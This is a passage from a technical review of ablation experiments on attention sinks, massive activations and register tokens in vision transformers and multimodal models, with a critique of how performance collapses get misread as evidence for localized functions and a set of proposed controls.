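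The key edit is a poor test of what these sinks do. It changed the output of Gemma-4-12B considerably on V*, but the strongest image token's share of the image attention fell only from 15% to 13%. Fewer than half of the tokens the edit selected in Gemma-4 were sinks by the paper's definition, so some of the change in output may come from edits to other tokens. The size of the effect also varied in a way that Zhang and colleagues could not explain. For Gemma-4-12B, the divergence was 0.531 on V*, 0.085 on the larger HR-Bench images and 0.002 on the smaller ones.

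The contribution measurements are more direct, and show that these tokens add a large vector to later computation. They don't show whether that vector contains information about the particular image. A sink that takes the place of the text sink might supply nearly the same vector for every input, as the text sink in LLaMA2-7B does. Replacing the Gemma-4 sinks' values with their averages over many images would test this.

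### Preventing the massive activation

Ngnawé and colleagues disabled a different part of the mechanism, the trigger direction t that makes one layer's MLP write a visual spike. Let x_i be image token i's vector just before that MLP. With t scaled to length one, the intervention gives the MLP

x′_i = x_i − (t · x_i) t

in place of x_i. The residual stream still carries the original x_i, so the token loses nothing that earlier layers had written.

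The edit is small for most tokens. A token whose cosine with t is 0.02 loses 0.04% of its squared length. Spike tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B typically have a cosine of 0.28 and lose about 8%. The team applied the edit to every image token, but a version restricted to tokens well aligned with t had to change only one or two per image in eight of the models, three in Pixtral-12B and nine in Molmo2-8B.

In the four models where the intervention did not eliminate spikes on clean images, it made them 45 to 81% less frequent. In eight models (all but Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B), 1,599 of 1,600 answers to yes-or-no questions about objects stayed the same. Only about 610 of those 1,600 inputs had a spike before the intervention, and about 104 still had one afterwards, so the result rests on roughly 500 inputs that lost a spike. It is still strong evidence that these models don't need the spike to answer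 questions about whether an object is present.

Corrupting an image often creates spikes and lowers accuracy, and the edit also helps test whether the spikes cause the loss. On 50 blurred images, Qwen2.5-VL-32B formed a spike every time, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. Preventing the spikes left accuracy at 80%. Across the ten models and six kinds of corruption, accuracy with the edit stayed within four points of accuracy without it. The new spikes are therefore unlikely to cause much of the loss.

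### Zeros that cause no collapse

For comparison, Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the input of the same MLP with zeros for every image token. A gated MLP without bias terms outputs zero when its input is zero, so it added nothing to any image token. This eliminated the spikes in all ten models. The median model still gave the same yes-or-no answer on 99% of questions, and the most affected model did so on 94%.

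This intervention writes zeros at every image position, but it is much milder than zeroing a token. The residual stream carries each token past the MLP unchanged, so the network loses only one layer's MLP update. Zeroing a token's whole vector would erase everything the earlier layers had accumulated in it.

The comparison also shows a weakness of yes-or-no answers as a measure. A model can lose a good deal of visual detail and still answer correctly whether there is a dog in the picture. Removing the trigger left the MLP's output for a typical image token almost unchanged, with a median cosine of 0.999, while zeroing removed that output entirely. Yet the answers barely differed between the two edits.

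### Captions that change

Longer answers were more sensitive in two of the models. Ngnawé and colleagues had each model caption 300 photographs and counted the captions whose wording did not change, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. As a control, they removed a random direction instead of the trigger. The last column gives CIDEr, which measures how closely the captions match ones people wrote for the same photographs.

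| Model | Images with a spike (%) | Captions unchanged, trigger removed (%) | Captions unchanged, random direction removed (%) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 79 → 0 | 79 | 82 | 0.191 → 0.194 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 → 0 | 81 | 86 | 0.361 → 0.369 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62 → 33 | 87 | 89 | 0.720 → 0.720 |
| Molmo2-8B | 100 → 40 | 53 | 88 | 0.208 → 0.216 |
| Pixtral-12B | 100 → 0 | 13 | 63 | 0.125 → 0.283 |

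The control matters because removing even a random direction rewords some captions. In the eight models with stable answers, the share of captions that changed was 1 to 5 percentage points higher when the trigger was removed than in the control. The difference was 35 points in Molmo2-8B and 50 in Pixtral-12B. These two models form spikes on every image, but that alone doesn't explain their larger differences, since Qwen3-VL-4B lost its spikes on 79% of the images and its captions changed little more than in the control.

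Testing only short answers would have missed the effect in Molmo2-8B. The model left 99% of its answers to open questions, such as what colour something is, unchanged, but only 53% of its captions. A caption has many more chances to diverge, because one changed word can alter everything the model writes after it.

Removing the spikes can change a caption's wording without making it worse. When Ngnawé and colleagues removed the trigger, Pixtral-12B's CIDEr caption score more than doubled, and its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 77% to 82%. The caption score also rose, from 0.123 to 0.234, when they eliminated the spikes by slightly altering the pixels instead. CIDEr rewards resemblance to short human captions, so the gains may reflect a change in length or style. Still, the results don't look like the loss of a visual ability. The team regards the function of visual spikes as an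 open question.

### Two interventions on Pixtral-12B

The two papers report different results for Pixtral-12B, but their interventions disable different things. The key edit left 97% of the model's V* answers unchanged, while trigger removal left only 13% of its captions unchanged. The key edit removes attention to the token but leaves the massive activation in the residual stream. Trigger removal eliminated the massive activation, but an image token still met the attention-sink threshold on every input, as before. In the other nine models, trigger removal eliminated the massive activations too, and attention sinks disappeared or became very rare.

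One possible reason is that Pixtral's largest activation was still very large after the edit. Its typical peak fell from about 17,000 times the layer's median magnitude to 664 times. If the other entries in a 5,120-coordinate vector all had the median magnitude, a coordinate 664 times that size would still make up about 99% of the squared length. Normalisation would then produce nearly the same vector as before the edit, and so nearly the same key. This can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL3.5-8B lost its attention sinks even though its remaining activations were larger than Pixtral's.

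Since the sink survived, its loss cannot explain Pixtral's new captions. The massive activation may affect the text by a route other than attention to the sink. Layer 2 produces both the text and image spikes in Pixtral, so any side effect of the edit on ordinary image tokens would also pass through almost the whole network. Pixtral's captions are also easily disturbed, since 37% changed in the control.

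The caption figures in the two papers are not enough to settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues give Pixtral a caption score of 0.73 after the key edit, but their table doesn't define the score, so it can't be compared directly with the 13%, which counts identical wording. Even InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks to edit and so is nearly untouched, scored only 0.87. A fair comparison would apply both edits to the same photographs and count unchanged captions in the same way.

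### Disabling the text sink

All of these edits leave the text sink intact. Experiments on models that process video and sound instead remove the text sink's massive activations or the attention it receives. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* sets the two main sink coordinates of Qwen2.5-Omni to zero in different sets of tokens and tests the model with questions about videos, such as whether a helicopter is visible.

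| Tokens whose sink coordinates became zero | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.60 |
| All tokens | 0.00 |
| The text sink only | 0.00 |
| One random token with φ ≥ 20 | 69.87 |
| All tokens with φ ≥ 20 except the text sink | 71.06 |

Changing two numbers in one token reduced the score to zero, while the same change in every other token that passed the φ test, about a quarter of the input, had almost no effect. A model that only lacked some information could still guess some answers correctly, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers.

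A milder version zeroed only the largest coordinate of the text sink's key, which was enough to suppress attention to the sink. Accuracy on two video benchmarks fell from 65.79% to 61.31% and from 54.14% to 48.62%. In a second model, video-SALMONN2+, it fell from 56.73% to 51.07% and from 51.71% to 37.76%. The paper concludes that the sink's key carries meaningful information. The results also fit the rival explanation that ordinary tokens contribute too much because no comparable sink remains to absorb the attention that the text sink received.

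Another test from the same paper suggests that the direction of the text sink's value vector matters. The researchers turned the output of each attention head towards that direction without changing its length. Over five runs of the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model, average accuracy on one benchmark rose from 40.19% to 40.90%. Turning the outputs towards the value of a random video token lowered it to 36.38%, and turning them towards the average over heads lowered it to 22.50%. The gain is too small to mean much, but the losses show that turning the outputs towards the sink's value disrupts the model far less than turning them in the other two directions.

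### Removing heads that attend to the sink

Some researchers prune heads that give most of their attention to a sink, reasoning that these heads contribute little because the sink's value vector is short. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* tested this by removing heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time, and reports six of them in detail. The two middle columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions where sound may mislead the model about the picture and on questions where the picture may mislead it about the sound.

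| Head | Attention on the sink (%) | Questions about the picture | Questions about the sound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 75.5 | +0.88 | +0.48 | +1.36 |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 66.3 | +0.26 | +0.87 | +1.14 |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 70.0 | +0.62 | +0.09 | +0.70 |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 77.6 | −3.43 | −0.48 | −3.91 |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 87.7 | −2.55 | −0.13 | −2.68 |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 75.0 | −1.32 | −0.44 | −1.76 |

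The paper labels the last column "overall", but each figure is the sum of the two changes, apart from rounding. The average change per question type is half that, so the gains are between 0.35 and 0.68 points. With hundreds of heads to choose from, a few would show gains of that size by chance. The losses are larger, especially on questions about the picture. Removing the head with the most attention on the sink is harmful, so a high sink score is not enough to mark a head as redundant.

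Such a head can still matter. For example, suppose it gives 88% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and 12% to tokens whose value vectors have length 1 and point in the same direction. The sink contributes 0.088 to the output and the other tokens contribute 0.12, so most of the output comes from the tokens that receive only 12% of the attention.

Removing the head removes both the information it passes on about the video and the constant vector from the sink. Accuracy could fall because later layers needed that information, or only because they had come to rely on the constant vector. Replacing the head's output with its average over many videos would help to distinguish these two causes.

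## When a collapse is taken for a localized visual function

### From a collapse to a claim about counting

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how a vision encoder helps a model count objects. They zero 40 background patch tokens halfway through the encoder, find that counting accuracy falls from 70% to 20%, and conclude that these tokens hold the count. The conclusion can go wrong as follows:

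1. Three of the 40 tokens are high-norm tokens, which the experimenter did not look for.
2. Zeroing those three removes large values that attention and normalisation depend on, and the disturbance spreads to tokens all over the image.
3. The model gets worse at most things, including counting.
4. The experimenter has tested only counting, and so assigns counting to the 40 tokens.

The measurements in this example are correct, and zeroing the 40 tokens really did cause the drop. The mistake is to treat the drop as evidence for one explanation when the other predicts it equally well. In terms of odds,

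odds after the test = odds before × P(drop | tokens hold the count) / P(drop | zeroing disrupts the model)

If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the experiment has taught us nothing about where the count is.

An experimenter can easily ablate outliers by accident. If 3 of 576 tokens are outliers, a random tenth of the tokens has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of including at least one, and a random quarter has a 58% chance. The risk is higher for sets of background tokens, where outliers are more common, and for sets chosen by the attention they receive. Comparing the ablation of object tokens with that of background tokens could therefore make the background look essential.

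### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, and ran three video games on it. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one.

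On a literal reading, the last group contains "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, which are not specific to any one game.

The 1,560 lesions that stopped all three games are the closest match to zeroed outliers. An experimenter who tested only one game would have found, on average, about 1,755 transistors that the game seemed to need ((3 × 1,560 + 2 × 200 + 186)/3). About 89% of these also stop the other two games. Testing more games reveals this overlap, but it doesn't prove that the 186 transistors that stopped only one game are specialised, since a fourth game might need them too. Jonas and Kording suggest controlling the exact code that the chip runs, so that a lesion affects one known operation. In a vision model, the nearest equivalent is a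 pair of images that differ only in the number of objects.

Their lesion also resembles zeroing because it inserted a value instead of removing a part. They forced each transistor's input high, which left the transistor permanently on. Forcing each one off instead might have produced a different list.

Parodi and colleagues cite the microprocessor study as a parallel to zero-ablation, but the two errors differ. The chip does need its adder to run Donkey Kong, and the mistake is to infer that the adder is specialised for that game. In the register experiments, zeroing created the apparent need for image-specific content, at least on the tasks tested. A better replacement value corrects the error in the register experiments but not the one about the adder.

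### Functional claims in an earlier account of the register results

Felipe Parodi, one of the researchers who exposed the problem with zeroing registers, had earlier drawn functional conclusions from this method. His blog post *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers* (2026) described a "double dissociation" between the CLS token and the registers. In neuroscience, the term means that one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, while another impairs B and spares A. In the models with registers, zeroing the CLS token impaired classification and spared segmentation, but zeroing the registers impaired both, which is a general failure rather than a selective loss. The selective loss from zeroing the CLS token is unsurprising, because the classifier takes only that token as input.

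The post also assigned roles to individual registers. In the small DINOv2 model, zeroing the second register lowered classification by 4.9 points, while zeroing any other single register lowered it by less than 0.2 points. Parodi called the second register a low-level specialist and the other three semantic generalists. Zeroing four random patches did no harm, which the post took as evidence that the effects were specific to registers. The effects were specific to registers, but the disruption explanation predicts this too.

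This was only partly a misreading, because the same post reported that fixing registers at their means left classification intact. It concluded that their image-specific content was irrelevant and that they served as a scaffold for attention. But it also called registers "load-bearing" and recommended using the specialised ones for different tasks.

Parodi and colleagues later added the noise and shuffle controls and extended all the replacements to patch-level tasks. Their paper drops the claim of specialist roles and presents the single-register results as exploratory, since a probe can find class information in a register even if the model does not need it. The index of Parodi's blog now lists a March 2026 post titled *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Function in Vision Transformers*, with a summary attributing the collapse to the zero vector rather than the registers. The paper keeps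 the claim that registers protect patches from losing the CLS token, but the evidence for it still comes from zeroing.

The earlier post says the registers were zeroed at the final layer, but the paper reports the same figures for zeroing them after nearly every layer. Zeroing them only at the final layer could not have produced these figures, because no attention step follows that layer's output, so erasing the registers there could not affect the CLS token or the patches.

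### Sparse-autoencoder features in registers

Researchers can also ablate parts of a token. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision*, did this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. For a token vector x, the autoencoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

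x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each coordinate of f(x) is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. Training rewards a close match between x̂ and x and penalises having many active features. The hope is that each feature then stands for something recognisable, which researchers try to name by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Varma's team had a vision-language model describe nine such patches per feature.

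They trained separate autoencoders on layer 8 of the small DINOv2 models, with and without registers. They ablated features by setting five coordinates of the encoding f(x) to zero and decoding the result, then measured how far the cosine similarity between the model's normal and altered representations fell.

| Tokens the autoencoder was trained on | Drop, five most active features (%) | Drop, five least active features (%) |
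|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17 | 47.05 |
| High-norm patches | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86 | 7.39 |

The paper's abstract presents the 48.17% drop as evidence that registers and high-norm patches have different functions, with register features representing high-level concepts. If the drop came from losing those concepts, removing the most active features should cause a much larger drop than removing the least active ones. The difference is only 1.12 percentage points, about 2% of the effect.

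It is unclear how much more the second figure shows, because the paper doesn't make clear what "least active" means. In a sparse code, most features are already zero. If Varma's team chose among all the features, the five least active were probably already zero, and the edit only replaced x with x̂. The whole 47.05% would then come from poor reconstruction, and reconstruction was in fact poor for registers, with a cosine similarity between x̂ and x of only about 0.63.

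If the top five and bottom five features were chosen only from active features, the two sets may have been nearly the same. A figure caption gives six active features per token, although the methods section describes a type of autoencoder with no fixed number. With six, the two sets share four features. Deleting either set would then remove most of the code, so similar damage would be expected even if meaning mattered.

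The missing baseline is the drop when x̂ replaces x with no features removed. If that drop is also near 47%, removing the features accounts for almost none of the damage. Poor reconstruction can't be the only factor, because the autoencoder for high-norm patches rebuilt its tokens about as badly and the drop there was only 0.31%. The rest of the network must be much more sensitive to registers than to those patches.

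### The authors' explanation

Varma and colleagues investigated the near tie by replacing registers with their means, one register at a time. Replacing the first lowered the similarity by about 0.01, and replacing a second lowered it to about 0.50.

They infer that the four registers work as a shared buffer that can lose one member but fails if it loses more. When it fails, signals like those of high-norm patches reappear in the attention maps. After the failure, the same five features were the most active whatever the image showed. On this account, the size of the drop depends mainly on whether the edit exceeds the buffer's capacity, and less on what the removed features mean. Such a general collapse removes most of the support that the 48.17% figure seemed to give to the idea of specialised, concept-carrying features.

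The explanation has two problems. If the team read the five features from registers it had just set to the mean, the features would be the same for every image, because the autoencoder would receive the same input each time. It is also unclear which outliers the registers would be suppressing, since Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patch tokens in the small DINOv2 model even without registers.

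### A disagreement over mean replacement

The abrupt drop is hard to reconcile with Parodi and colleagues' results. They replaced all four registers with means in what appears to be the same small DINOv2 model, and the patch vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.959 with their normal versions, or 0.999 in DINOv3. Even when they zeroed all four registers in DINOv2, the similarity was 0.605. Replacing two registers with means therefore seems to have done more damage in the first study than zeroing all four did in theirs.

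| | Varma and colleagues | Parodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registers replaced | One at a time, up to four | All four together |
| Place of the edit | Layer 8 | Every layer from the second onward |
| Source of the mean | Unspecified | A separate mean for each layer, from 5,000 images |
| Measure | Similarity of the "representation" | Similarity of each patch vector after the final normalisation |

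An edit at one layer should usually be milder, because later layers can rebuild what it removed, but it could also introduce an error that grows. A layer's output for the mean input generally differs from its mean output, so a register set to its mean only once can drift away from typical values in later layers. Parodi and colleagues prevent this drift by resetting the registers to typical values after every layer.

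The kind of mean may matter too. According to Parodi's earlier post, the second register in this model has a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the others. If Varma's team inserted an average over all four registers, that average would be a poor substitute for the second register.

The same register might explain why the drop came at the second step. It receives 16.1% of the CLS token's last-layer attention, out of 17.9% for all four registers. If Varma's team replaced the registers in numerical order, the second step was the first to replace the one that matters most, and the model has no "safety margin" of one register. Replacing the second register alone would test this. The order of replacement would not explain the size of the drop, because Parodi and colleagues also replaced that register and found little change.

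Finally, the measures may not be comparable. If Varma's similarity score includes the registers themselves, replacing them lowers the score directly. If it uses vectors from before the final normalisation, a few large coordinates could dominate the score. Running both protocols with the same measure would remove this problem. Until then, the 0.50 figure is weak evidence for a capacity limit.

### Empty answers as evidence for a circuit

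Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference in *Where Hallucinations Live*, but they ablate a layer's attention output instead of a set of outlier tokens. They studied multimodal models that represent images with codes from a fixed codebook. They argue that the first layer's attention carries a faulty signal that makes these models report absent objects. To test this, they set that layer's attention output to zero. In a model called Liquid, the share of "yes" answers to questions about whether an object is present fell from 78% to 0%, and every open-ended answer was empty.

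Hegde and colleagues did not count this as a cure. They devised a check based on g, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". An ablated model passes if the spread of g across questions has shrunk less than threefold and g averages more than 0.5 higher when the true answer is "yes" than when it is "no". Other ablation studies could adopt this check as an easy way to detect a model that no longer responds to its input.

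The paper still treats a collapse in accuracy after ablation as a sign that the targeted circuit is present. But the same ablation lowered accuracy by 34.3 points in Qwen2.5-VL and by 30.9 in Emu3, two models that lack the circuit by the paper's own criteria. A collapse therefore can't show that the circuit exists. The better evidence for the circuit in Liquid comes from separate measurements of attention and of how corrupted images change the hidden vectors.

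The case is stronger for VILA-U, which passed the check. Zeroing attention raised its accuracy at layers 0 and 1, lowered it at layers 2 and 4, and had no effect at layers 8 and 16. General damage would not predict this pattern. Scaling the first layer's output to 75%, 50% and 25% improved accuracy by 8.67, 8.17 and 12.30 points, compared with 4.23 points for scaling it to zero. Going from 25% to zero may therefore do some damage, even where the ablation helps overall.

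### Where the misreading is still only a risk

The counting example is hypothetical. None of the studies discussed here zeroed a group of patch tokens that happened to include outliers and then credited the group with counting, reading or another visual ability. The main token-replacement experiments on multimodal models replaced tokens with means, which makes this mistake less likely. The risk follows from two measured facts: zeroing two massive activations is enough to damage CLIP, and outliers gather over background.

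Earlier researchers were also more careful than Parodi and colleagues suggest when they claim that nobody had applied such replacement controls to registers in vision transformers. Sun and colleagues fixed registers at their means in 2024.

### Controls and what they predict

The table lists six controls for the earlier example of the 40 background tokens. "Disruption" means that zeroing the outliers broke the model and that none of the tokens stores the count.

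| Control | Result if the tokens hold the count | Result under disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the 40 tokens with plausible vectors that lack the right count | Counting still fails | Counting recovers |
| Zero 40 random tokens | Little loss | Little loss, unless the set includes outliers |
| Zero other tokens with the same norms | Counting mostly survives | Counting fails again |
| Test unrelated tasks after zeroing the 40 tokens | Counting suffers most | Many tasks suffer |
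| Apply the plausible replacement to a component known to carry image content | The ability that needs it fails | The ability that needs it fails |
| Zero the 40 tokens except the three outliers | Counting still fails | Counting survives |

Zeroing random tokens is a common control, but it is a poor way to distinguish a collapse from a localized visual function because both explanations usually predict little loss. It mainly rules out the possibility that removing any 40 tokens would have had the same effect.

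Replacing the tokens with plausible vectors is the best way to distinguish a general collapse from the loss of a localized visual function, provided the new vectors don't encode the right answer. A mean vector or one swapped in from another image may still encode it if most test images show the same number of objects, so it is better to take the replacement from an image with a different count, say five. If the model then repeatedly answers "five", the tokens very likely carry the count, since a general breakdown would not consistently produce that error.

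Norm-matched tokens are hard to find because an image may have only a few outliers, all of which may be in the ablated set. Tokens should also be matched on the attention they receive, since a high norm does not reliably identify sinks.

Comparisons with unrelated tasks can be misleading when some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. For instance, zeroing DINOv2's registers hurt classification far more than retrieval. The experimenter can first add noise to every token and measure how much performance drops on each task, then check whether the ablation hurts counting more than the noise does.

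Replacing the component with known content tests the method, and both explanations predict the same result. Parodi and colleagues used the CLS token for this test. For visual tokens in a language model, replacing the tokens of the object being asked about would be a more demanding test. If the model's answers about that object stay intact, the replacement method could not have detected a loss of content elsewhere.

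If the model can still count when the three outliers are left out of the ablation, the outliers themselves may store the count. Replacing their vectors with those of outliers from another image would test this. Alternatively, an experimenter can first move the outliers to an added token, as Jiang and colleagues did, and then zero any group of patches without zeroing the outliers.

### Reading no drop as no information

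The opposite error is to conclude that a token is empty because removing it changes nothing. Jonas and Kording tested only whether three games reached their first frame, so some of the 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect might still have been needed later in a game.

A network can contain information that it does not use. *Lab Note* (2026) reports that in vision transformers, the CLS token contains information about the image's label in early layers, but later layers do not use it.

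Several tokens can also hold the same information. In the small DINOv2 model, probes identified an image's category from any one of three registers with 61 to 64% accuracy, close to the 67.3% from the CLS token. Yet swapping the registers between images did not harm classification. The registers therefore hold category information, but classification does not depend on their copy.

Varma and colleagues' result for high-norm patches can lead to the same mistake. They compare a 48.17% drop for register features with a 0.31% drop for high-norm patches and conclude that register features are about 150 times as important for keeping the representation stable. But they defined high-norm patches as the 2.37% with the largest norms, in a model that has no distinct group of outliers. If their measure averages similarity over all patches, a change in so few would barely affect it. Even if those tokens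 became orthogonal to their original values and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 2.37 points.

A small sample can also miss an effect. If none of n independent answers changes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change is about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 questions and 0.3% for 1,000.

When two sets of tokens each hold enough information to answer the question, removing only one set has no effect, and testing more questions doesn't change that. The experimenter has to remove both sets to see the loss. The overview and the detailed tiles in InternVL3.5 come close to this case.
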